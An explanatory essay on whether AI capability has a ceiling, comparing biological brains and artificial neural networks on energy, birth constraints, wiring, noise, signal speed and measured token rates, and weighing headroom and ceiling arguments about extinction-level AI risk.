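# Brains, Artificial Neural Networks and the Limits of AI Capability

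## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown steadily more capable since the early 2010s, largely because developers have built bigger systems and given them more data and computing power. The brains of human ancestors also grew, roughly tripling in size over two to three million years before the growth stopped. Philosophers, computer scientists and neuroscientists disagree about whether AI will stop improving too and, if so, at what level.

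Much of the interest in this question comes from the study of catastrophic risk. Some researchers fear that AI could reach extinction-level capability, enough for one system, or many together, to cause the death of all humans. Often they have in mind superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A ceiling on AI would remove that fear only if it were low enough to rule out extinction-level capability.

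### Brains and artificial networks

A brain is a biological neural network, in which living nerve cells, or neurons, connect at contact points called synapses. The human brain has somewhat fewer than a hundred billion neurons. Input from a neuron's synapses causes small changes in its voltage. When these push the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down its output fibre. At the far end, the spike usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes those strengths. Most neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes.

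An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. If the numbers 2 and 3 arrive at a unit with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, the total is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 3) + 1, or −1. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were 1 instead of −1, the total would be 5 and the unit would pass on 5. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, defines parameters as the learned numerical values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A parameter is roughly comparable to the strength of a synapse.

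Artificial neural networks resemble brains only loosely. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) list many features of real neurons that artificial units leave out. For instance, a real neuron's branches combine signals locally before the cell fires, and gene activity and chemical networks inside the cell alter how it responds. They infer that highly simplified units with highly simplified synapses "will certainly not suffice" for human-like intelligence. That is a strong inference to draw from anatomy alone, since a machine might reach the same results by other means. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist it would have to carry out the same amount of computation.

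Training sets the parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. The training program measures the error, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce it, shifts every parameter slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Inference is running the finished network, for example to answer a user's question. A brain doesn't separate training from inference, because its synapses keep changing while it works.

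Developers can use extra computing power in training or in inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes some of the previous year's gains to "inference-time scaling", in which a model uses more computation to produce intermediate steps before giving a final answer. A shortage that limits training, such as a lack of fresh text, does not necessarily limit inference as much.

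### Measuring computation

The usual unit of computational work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The little unit described above performs two multiplications and two additions, so it does four FLOP. A large network does roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so a network with a trillion parameters, all in use, does about two trillion FLOP for every token it produces.

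FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which a machine does it. (Many authors write FLOPS for the rate.) The supercomputer Frontier, the fastest in the world when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1.7 billion billion operations a second, and draws 21 million watts. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Frontier would need nearly two years at its full rated speed for a run of that size. The comparison is rough because AI chips use less precise numbers than those used to rate Frontier.

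An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. The term comes up often in this debate because the estimates are so wide. In a 2012 survey of the advantages that digital minds might have, Kaj Sotala cites an earlier estimate that running a computer copy of a human brain would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Such estimates are difficult partly because neurons do not do decimal arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan warn that it may be a mistake to measure a nervous system in FLOP/s at all.

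### Two opposed arguments

Those who expect AI to go far beyond human ability tend to rely on some version of what may be called the headroom argument:

1. Constraints particular to animals (food supply, birth, wiring, slow signals) hold the human brain to its present size, speed and power.
2. Artificial neural networks lack those constraints.
3. The limits that artificial networks do have lie far above human level.
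4. Therefore the brain's ceiling tells us little about AI's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he observes that skull volume and metabolism restrict the number of neurons, whereas computer hardware can expand to very high physical limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near them. They say so in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

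If animals have constraints that machines lack, the upper limit on a brain's capability is a poor guide to a machine's, but the machine's could still be lower. Any conclusion about how high AI's limit is depends on the third premise, which nobody can establish by studying brains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one chapter of his book, Bostrom grants that we do not know how intelligent a biological or synthetic mind could be, but is confident that synthetic minds can be much more intelligent than biological ones.

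Against this stands what may be called the ceiling argument:

1. All computation is physical: it takes energy, material, space and time.
2. Each further gain in capability costs a multiple of the last.
3. Machines are already near the bounds that physics and cost impose.
4. Those bounds lie below extinction-level capability.
5. Therefore AI will level off before it could cause human extinction.

Stiefel and Coggan, who work at the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, argue that a superintelligence running on present-day chips would need far more energy than a large industrial country can supply. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let neural networks run on less memory, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that digital computation is close to its physical limits and that scaling has perhaps one or two years left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually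 means AI that can do whatever humans can.)

Dettmers sums up the rising cost of progress as "linear progress needs exponential resources". If each equal step of improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, a developer who multiplies the budget by a thousand gets three more steps. A fourth would require another tenfold increase, and progress would end only when the money, electricity or chips ran out. Rising costs therefore imply a ceiling only when combined with a claim about how large those supplies can become and how much software can lower the cost of a step.

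Neither Dettmers nor Stiefel and Coggan argue separately for the fourth premise. Stiefel and Coggan dispute the prospect of an "AI takeover" by a superintelligence, while Dettmers disputes the prospect of AGI and superintelligence themselves. Dettmers also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring it to do economically useful physical work, which involves robotics. Their conclusions are reassuring about extinction only if nothing short of superintelligence, or of AGI in Dettmers's sense, would be dangerous enough to cause it.

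They also draw opposite lessons from the brain. Stiefel and Coggan take it as proof that matter can compute with far less energy than chips use, and they expect that machines built on biological principles might one day do the same. Dettmers argues that the human brain is already at a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed a larger one. A defender of the headroom argument can accept this last point, since the limit on how much energy a mother can absorb from food does not apply to a data centre.

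Nobody in the dispute denies that computation is physical. Bostrom writes of physical limits on hardware, and Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to what the laws of physics permit. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the idea that AI might improve itself far past human level, says in *The Singularity* (2010) that physics rules out unlimited growth in speed and intelligence, but that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. They disagree about where the limits lie and what level of capability matters.

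### Four questions about any limit

Arguments about limits on AI often conflate four questions: whether a limit exists, how far away it is, how fast AI is approaching it, and whether it lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Chalmers similarly distinguished an upper bound on possible intelligence from diminishing returns, and both from shortages of resources such as energy.

The easiest point to establish is that AI capability has some limit, but it is also the least informative. The speed of light limits how fast a car can go, but it doesn't help predict the top speed of next year's cars. Dettmers's opening premise, that computation is physical, is similarly true but uninformative. By itself, it is compatible with a limit just above today's systems or one a billion times higher.

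How far away the limit is depends on the kind of limit. A law of physics may limit every possible machine, a particular technology such as the silicon chip may reach its limit much sooner, and a budget may run out sooner still. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion concerns the silicon chip, and they say explicitly that superintelligence is not impossible in principle. People who accept the same physical law can still disagree enormously about how far away its limit is. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and the essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* accepts the thermodynamics but disputes the figure. Engineers have a similar disagreement about chips. In December 2025, Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, responded to claims that AI was approaching a hardware limit. According to the summary in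 Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu holds that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together would improve performance by another order of magnitude.

The speed of AI progress is a separate question. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares finding good ideas to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. These are reasons to expect slower growth. Thorstad says they do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, and he allows that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only modestly beyond present knowledge.

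His own figures show that slow growth can reach the same level as fast growth, but much later. A quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, while one that grows by 2 percent a year takes almost 350. The slower growth gives people far more time to prepare. In other cases, growth slows so sharply that it has a ceiling. Chalmers considers a sequence in which one generation of AI improves on its predecessor by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. If the halving continues forever, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. The phrase "diminishing returns" does not tell us whether returns shrink that sharply, so we have to measure them.

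The remaining question is whether the limit lies below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even "merely human-level" AI could overcome humanity if its numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. If he is right, a proof that AI can never surpass the best human minds would not rule out this danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that strong superiority on one or two dimensions might also give AI a decisive advantage. Both suggestions need an account of how such systems would defeat people, but they show that the dangerous level could be quite different from the level of superintelligence.

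AI has many capabilities, and each can have a different limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged" because the same system may excel at a hard task and fail at a simpler one. Chalmers points out that growth in one capacity, such as programming, brings growth in another, such as science or warfare, only to the extent that the two are correlated. We could therefore infer very little about AI's skill at designing pathogens from a limit on its skill at folding laundry.

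The level of intelligence chosen can outweigh every other number in a calculation. In their main estimate, Stiefel and Coggan assume that a superintelligence must be three times as intelligent as all eight billion living humans combined. If it only has to be three times as intelligent as one human, the power it needs falls by a factor of eight billion, but they still put that power at about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

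## What limits the size and power of a brain

The headroom argument starts from the claim that constraints specific to animals keep the human brain from being larger and more powerful. Biologists have studied food, childbirth, wiring and the unreliability of very thin nerve fibres as possible constraints. The evidence is better for some than for others, and a limit on the number of neurons does not necessarily limit intelligence.

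### Energy

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest. Most mammals spend only 3 to 4 percent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8 percent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development. The share is far higher in human newborns, at 87 percent according to the review and 65 percent according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

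The brain draws about as much power as a dim light bulb. Estimates depend on what one measures, but commonly quoted figures run from 12 to 20 watts. A 70-kilogram man burns roughly 1,600 kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels) a day at rest, and the brain's share, a fifth of that, is a little over 15 watts. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, gives figures for the brain's oxygen and glucose use that imply about 18 and 25 watts respectively.

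The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel found that neurons use about the same amount of energy in large brains as in small ones. She combined published measurements of glucose use in awake animals of six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human) with her own neuron counts. The number of neurons varied more than 1,200-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40 percent. In all six species, a billion neurons use about 6 kcal a day. The human brain needs about 516 kcal a day because it has 86 billion neurons, each of which uses about as much energy as a mouse's.

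Neurons use most of this energy for signalling. Herculano-Houzel cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of a neuron's energy goes into transmission that uses glutamate, the main chemical by which neurons excite one another, and 13 percent into keeping the cell's membrane charged. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire only a few spikes a second on average (Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024). The cortex's 16 billion neurons together use about 12 watts, so a spike and everything it sets off use at most a few ten-billionths of a joule. If the same neurons fired ten times as often, and the energy used for signalling rose in proportion, the cortex alone would need about 100 watts, more than the whole body uses at rest.

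An animal has to eat enough to cover these costs, and it has only so many hours a day in which to do it. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, modelled the problem for primates that live on raw food. They set the energy an animal can eat in a day equal to the energy its body and brain use:

hours of feeding × 25.4 × M⁰·⁵²⁶ = 70 × M⁰·⁷⁵ + 6 × N

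M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons in billions, and both sides are in kcal a day. For a 70-kilogram human with 86 billion neurons, the body uses 1,694 kcal a day and the brain 516, a total of 2,210. A primate of that weight eating raw food takes in about 237 kcal an hour, so it would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day to get that much.

Growing a larger body doesn't help for long, because the body's energy needs rise faster than the rate at which it can eat. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs 24 kilograms. Gorillas feed for almost eight hours a day on average and have an estimated 33 billion neurons. A gorilla with a brain as large for its body as a human's would have another 122 billion neurons and need more than two extra hours of feeding a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that human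 ancestors, beginning with *Homo erectus* almost two million years ago, probably escaped the trade-off between body size and neuron count by cooking, which lets the gut extract more energy from food.

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, built a similar model and reached the opposite conclusion. Because a body uses much more energy than a brain, a small loss of weight frees enough energy for a great many neurons. In their example, a 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons could slim to 100 kilograms and support 60 billion on the same food. The most important factor in their model is how many calories an animal finds per hour, which eating more meat would raise without fire. The archaeology also fits the cooking hypothesis poorly, because the oldest site that they count as strong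 evidence of controlled fire is about 790,000 years old, and by then brains had been growing for well over a million years. In their feeding experiment, mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw.

Both teams calculated animals' energy needs from body mass instead of measuring them. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel then divided the calculated need by observed feeding hours to get hourly intake, so their model was bound to predict feeding hours fairly well. Researchers can now measure daily energy use directly by giving an animal water that contains rare isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes leave its body. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* reports from such measurements that humans use the most energy for their size among the great apes, followed by chimpanzees and bonobos, then gorillas, then orangutans. The energy budget has therefore evolved, and the limit on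 the number of neurons has changed with it.

Dettmers makes the much stronger claim that one can calculate a primate's number of neurons with 99 percent accuracy from its average calorie intake. He cites no source, but he may have in mind Herculano-Houzel's data on six species, in which the brain's glucose use rises almost perfectly linearly with its number of neurons. However, the brain's glucose use is not the same as the animal's calorie intake. Gorillas are a counterexample to his claim. In the 2012 model, a 125-kilogram gorilla needs about 2,800 kcal a day and has 33 billion neurons, while a human needs about 2,200 kcal and has 86 billion.

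Adding body mass would improve the prediction, but 99 percent would still be very hard to reach. The brain's share is what remains after subtracting the body's much larger energy use, so a 10 percent error in the estimate of 1,694 kcal for the human body shifts the calculated number of neurons by 28 billion, a third of the brain's total. *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines* lists direct measurements of energy use for 18 primate species, which could be used to test the claim properly.

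### Birth

Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but giving birth to large-headed human babies favours a wide one. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. On this account, babies are so helpless because they have to be born before their brains have grown very far. *Take it to the limit*, which defends the importance of the pelvis, puts a newborn human's brain at 28 percent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 percent in other primates.

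In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that pregnancy ends when the mother's energy use approaches the highest rate she can sustain, roughly twice her basal rate (the energy she uses at complete rest). *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* reports their observation that human pregnancies last longer than one would expect for a primate of our size, and produce bigger babies with bigger brains. That is hard to explain if the pelvis forces babies out early. The article also describes experiments in which Warrener and colleagues found that women's wider pelvises did not make their walking or running less efficient.

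The energy account is also disputed. *Take it to the limit* objects that the ceiling of 2.0 to 2.1 times the basal rate comes from one study of twelve women, and that people may be able to sustain 2.5 times the basal rate. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short but argues that the pelvis can still constrain birth, since several pressures probably shaped the length of gestation. A June 2026 review, *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy*, likewise treats both the pelvis and the mother's metabolism as constraints.

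On either account, birth limits a newborn's brain much more directly than an adult's. *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* describes computer models of birth in australopithecines, early relatives of humans with brains about a third the size of ours. The models suggest that even australopithecine mothers could not, on average, deliver babies whose brains were as close to adult size as a newborn ape's. If so, the pelvis was already a tight fit before the brain tripled in size, and the brain could still triple because much of its growth took place after birth.

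Dettmers relies on a version of the energy account when he says that a pregnant woman could not feed two larger brains. This is implausible as a hard limit. At 6 kcal per billion neurons, an adult brain a tenth larger would need about 52 kcal more a day, less than a slice of bread provides. The fetus would need extra energy too, but its brain is little more than a quarter the size of an adult's. Neanderthals are also a counterexample. Cornélio and colleagues list brain volumes of 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for Neanderthals and 1,250 to 1,400 for *Homo sapiens*, so the largest Neanderthal brains were bigger than a typical modern one. Neanderthal mothers bore children for hundreds of thousands of years without modern farming or medicine.

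### Wiring and noise

Connecting every neuron directly to every other takes six links for four neurons and 28 for eight. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of possible links, so a brain that kept all its neurons equally well connected as it grew would soon consist mostly of wiring. According to Scientific American, larger brains instead group neurons with similar functions into densely connected modules, with few long fibres between them. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi told the magazine that the many specialised areas of large brains may be a way of coping with this problem and not necessarily a sign of greater intelligence.

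As brains get larger, the white matter (the bundles of long fibres) grows faster than the grey matter, which holds the main bodies of the neurons. The fibres, called axons, also get longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its pulses only about 40 percent faster. Thicker axons also take up more room, which pushes the parts of the brain further apart, so signals have further to travel. Signals take more than a hundred times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's.

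In most mammals, the typical neuron gets bigger as the brain does, but in primates only a few neurons grow much, so the rest stay small and close together. A rodent would need a brain of about 45 kilograms to hold the 86 billion neurons that fit in a 1.4-kilogram human brain.

Small neurons are useful, but Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, thinks noise has kept evolution from making them even smaller. A spike starts when ion channels, which are gates made of protein, open in a neuron's membrane and let charged atoms through. The gates are so light that ordinary heat can jolt them open. One accidental opening rarely matters in a thick axon, which has many gates, but it can set off a spike in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, which has few. Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that the brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times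 a second, and that slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Stiffer gates would open by accident less often, but the cell would have to use more energy to open them.

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, emphasise how precise neurons are. They report that a single optic nerve fibre can signal when a visual feature arrives to within a thousandth of a second, and they reject the idea that the brain needs billions of neurons mainly to average out noise. Their view is compatible with Laughlin's result, because axons may work very well at their present width even if they could not be much thinner.

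### How fast people can act

Zheng and Meister's best-known estimate is that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A skilled typist hits about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which gives 10 bits a second. A contestant solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in. That is 65 bits memorised in about 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits a second.

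Their other examples range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising strings of binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance, so "about 10" is accurate only to within a factor of about five. But they are interested in a far larger contrast. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, and a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10, as many as the whole person.

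*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that this rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. If a typist presses a key slightly harder, the text is the same and the rate does not change. For the same reason, the rate indicates little about how much computation went into a choice. A beginner and a world chess champion each produce 5 bits when picking one of 32 legal moves, even though the champion's choice is much better.

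Neurons that each carry 10 bits a second could together carry far more, so the low rate of behaviour needs another explanation. Zheng and Meister point out that people deal with one demanding task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining many at once would give them a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may be a legacy of the earliest nervous systems, which steered an animal towards food or away from danger. An animal can be in only one place and go in only one direction at a time. They say that how the brain's circuits impose the restriction remains an open question.

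The brain does not seem to be short of storage either. Zheng and Meister estimate that it has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing about 5 bits, for a total of 50 terabytes. They calculate that a person who took in information as fast as a champion card memoriser for a hundred years, without sleeping, would fill less than a hundredth of one percent of that. The comparison leaves out anything a person might learn without being able to report it, but Zheng and Meister argue that such learning adds little.

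### Whether human intelligence is at a physical limit

Dettmers concludes from the energy argument that human intelligence is "a physical boundary that we cannot cross". This follows only if the human brain cannot grow and a brain of fixed size cannot become more intelligent.

Whales and elephants show that a large enough body can support a much heavier brain than ours. But brain weight is only loosely related to intelligence. An elephant has about 97 percent of its neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* states that humans have more cortical neurons than any other mammal on record, including whales and elephants. However, counts for whales and dolphins are uncertain, and some published estimates put certain species above humans. The neurobiologist Gerhard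 Roth told Scientific American that the best predictors of intelligence across species are the number of cortical neurons and how fast they work. Only about a fifth of human neurons are in the cortex, so in principle a brain could gain by having a larger share there. But that would take much more energy. Herculano-Houzel finds that a cortical neuron uses at least ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum.

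Brain-scan studies of humans generally find a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for only 4 to 9 percent of the variation in scores. The layout of the connections seems to matter as well. Scientific American describes a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi, which found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and a 2009 study by Edward Bullmore and colleagues, which found that among 29 volunteers, those whose brain areas communicated most directly had better working memory. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small sample. Still, people with similar brain sizes and similar diets differ enormously in what they can do, for example in mathematics.

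A brain of the same size can also accomplish more in some circumstances than in others. *Homo sapiens* had brains of roughly the present size almost 200,000 years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and calculus about 350. Accumulated knowledge, tools and cooperation made these advances possible without additional neurons. So even if food had exactly determined how many neurons people had, it would not have determined what they could achieve.

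A weaker version of Dettmers's view is more plausible. Larger brains use more energy, have longer delays and need more wiring, and evolution may have found no way to improve much on the human brain without making these drawbacks much worse. Laughlin takes roughly this position in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the article. He doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, but expects each further increase in resources to bring a smaller improvement.

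### Which limits would also apply to a computer

Diet, childbirth and skull size limit brains because brains belong to animals. A computer doesn't have to get its energy from food or be small enough to be born, and its builders can house it in as large a building as they can afford. Attending to one task at a time is probably another limit of this kind. Whatever causes it, it is a feature of how animal brains are organised, and no law of physics requires every thinking machine to share it.

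Delay is a different kind of limit because no signal can travel faster than light. Any machine whose parts have to communicate with one another therefore slows down as it spreads out. Light takes about a millionth of a second to cross a building 300 metres wide. Using faster signals or having distant parts communicate less, as large brains do, can reduce the slowdown but not eliminate it.

Heat also limits size, because every working computer gives off heat that has to escape through its surface. If an object doubles in width, height and depth, it has eight times as much material producing heat but only four times the surface to release it. Laughlin counts heat among the drawbacks of a bigger brain, and engineers add cooling channels and fans to computers for the same reason.

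Noise also affects any device made of small enough parts, but the size at which it becomes serious depends on the material. Axons become unusable at around 150 nanometres. Scientific American reported that silicon chips already had features of 14 nanometres, and that engineers expected trouble below about 10 nanometres, where the presence or absence of a single boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably.

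## Which of the brain's limits artificial networks escape

In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom lists ten advantages that a digital mind might have over a biological one. Five concern hardware: faster components, faster signals, more components, more storage, and parts that do not tire or decay with age. The other five concern software. A digital mind is easy to edit and copy, its copies can share a goal and exchange memories directly, and programmers can give it specialised modules for subjects such as engineering, for which evolution gave humans none. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers much of the same ground and adds that machines might avoid some human errors of reasoning, such as answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Both lists predate large language models, so they can be tested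 against the systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Signals and size

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. Light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. Bostrom calculates that if a signal has to make a round trip between any two parts of a system within a hundredth of a second, a brain could be at most about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

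But the planet-sized machine would react no faster than the brain. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, points out that the fastest axons carry a signal about 10 centimetres in the thousandth of a second that a spike lasts. A signal in a computer covers about the same distance in one tick of a clock that ticks a billion times a second, so a chip running at that speed has no more room than a brain, relative to its clock. Faster signals allow a machine to be much quicker than a brain or much larger, but a machine that uses the whole advantage for speed cannot also use it for size.

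Artificial networks don't have to fit inside a skull, and developers already use this freedom to train large models on many thousands of chips. They have not yet built networks with more connections than a human brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model of 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

Brains and artificial networks differ clearly in short-term storage. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items at a time, though he warns against comparing that directly with a computer's memory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of text and images at once, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In plain text, that is about 750,000 words, more than most people read in a month.

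Adding processors does not speed up a single train of thought in proportion. Sotala explains this with Amdahl's law. If a computer can divide a fraction f of a task among n processors, the task goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95 percent of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times faster than one. A million are hardly any faster than a thousand, because the other 5 percent must still be done one step at a time. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could instead use the extra processors to follow more lines of thought at once.

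### The factor of 10,000

The best-known claim about machine speed compares transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, with neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Taking a billion switches a second as a round number, the ratio is

10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10⁷

They then suppose that a machine needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike:

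10⁷ ÷ 10³ = 10⁴

A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

The calculation counts only transistor switches that have to happen in sequence, because a chip could use hundreds of transistors in parallel to represent one neuron without taking any longer. It allows a thousand switches for a pulse whose strength changes a thousand times on its way, with each change depending on the one before, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very generous. This allowance does not cover the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. They know of no agreed figure for that, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand steps in sequence.

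The result also depends on how fast neurons fire. Bostrom uses a peak of 200 spikes a second and Cannell about 1,000. Cannell's figure would reduce the factor from 10,000 to 1,000, which would still be an enormous advantage. More importantly, Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what present-day transistors could do in purpose-built circuits, and do not claim that existing AI runs that fast.

### What sets the pace on real chips

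Most AI chips keep a network's parameters in memory and fetch them when needed. To produce a token, a language model has to use every parameter active for that token, and it normally cannot start on the next token until it has finished. For a large model, fetching the parameters often takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can fetch from memory each second, then matters much more than how fast the transistors switch, which is Cannell's main objection to comparing clock speeds.

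Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* gives the figures needed to work out an example. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each just fits. If the chip fetches all 70 billion bytes for every token, its speed is at most

(3.35 × 10¹²) ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 48 tokens a second

The same chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The chip can use each parameter it fetches for many users' conversations at once, so its total output can far exceed 48 tokens a second, but this doesn't speed up any single conversation.

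Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, reached nearly the same number by adding up delays. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. To work efficiently, the A100, an older Nvidia chip, needs at least 100 millionths of a second for each multiplication. A model with 100 layers needs at least two multiplications per layer, one after another, which comes to 20 thousandths of a second per token, or 50 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

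Cannell also argues that, for a given amount of power, a computer can have a large memory that it uses slowly or a small one that it uses quickly. The brain has the large, slow kind, which Cannell thinks is better for a learning machine, since such a machine has to store at least a record of its experience.

This explains why brains are slow, but it doesn't show that machines must be. Cannell calculates that a computer built like a brain, with each synapse storing its own strength and doing its own arithmetic, would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed. A single server with eight AI chips can draw that much. Nobody has built a brain-sized computer of that kind, but the cost of power would not prevent one from running a thousand times faster than a brain.

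### Measured speeds

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it silently at about 240. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so these rates are about 3 and 5 tokens a second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, produces 62.2 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8, or about 2.5 times as many in its fast mode. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas, runs a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

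| System | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Compared with silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard mode | 53 | 16 times | 10 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 times | 12 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 times | 140 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | about 17,000 | 5,100 times | 3,200 times |

At their ordinary speeds, leading models write 10 to 20 times as fast as people speak or read. These speeds are close to the 48 and 50 tokens a second calculated above, but hundreds of times lower than the factor of 10,000 would imply. The match with the calculated speeds is partly a coincidence, since developers split large models across several chips and trade speed against cost. Still, Cannell and Erdil are clearly right that one cannot infer a model's speed from its chip's clock speed.

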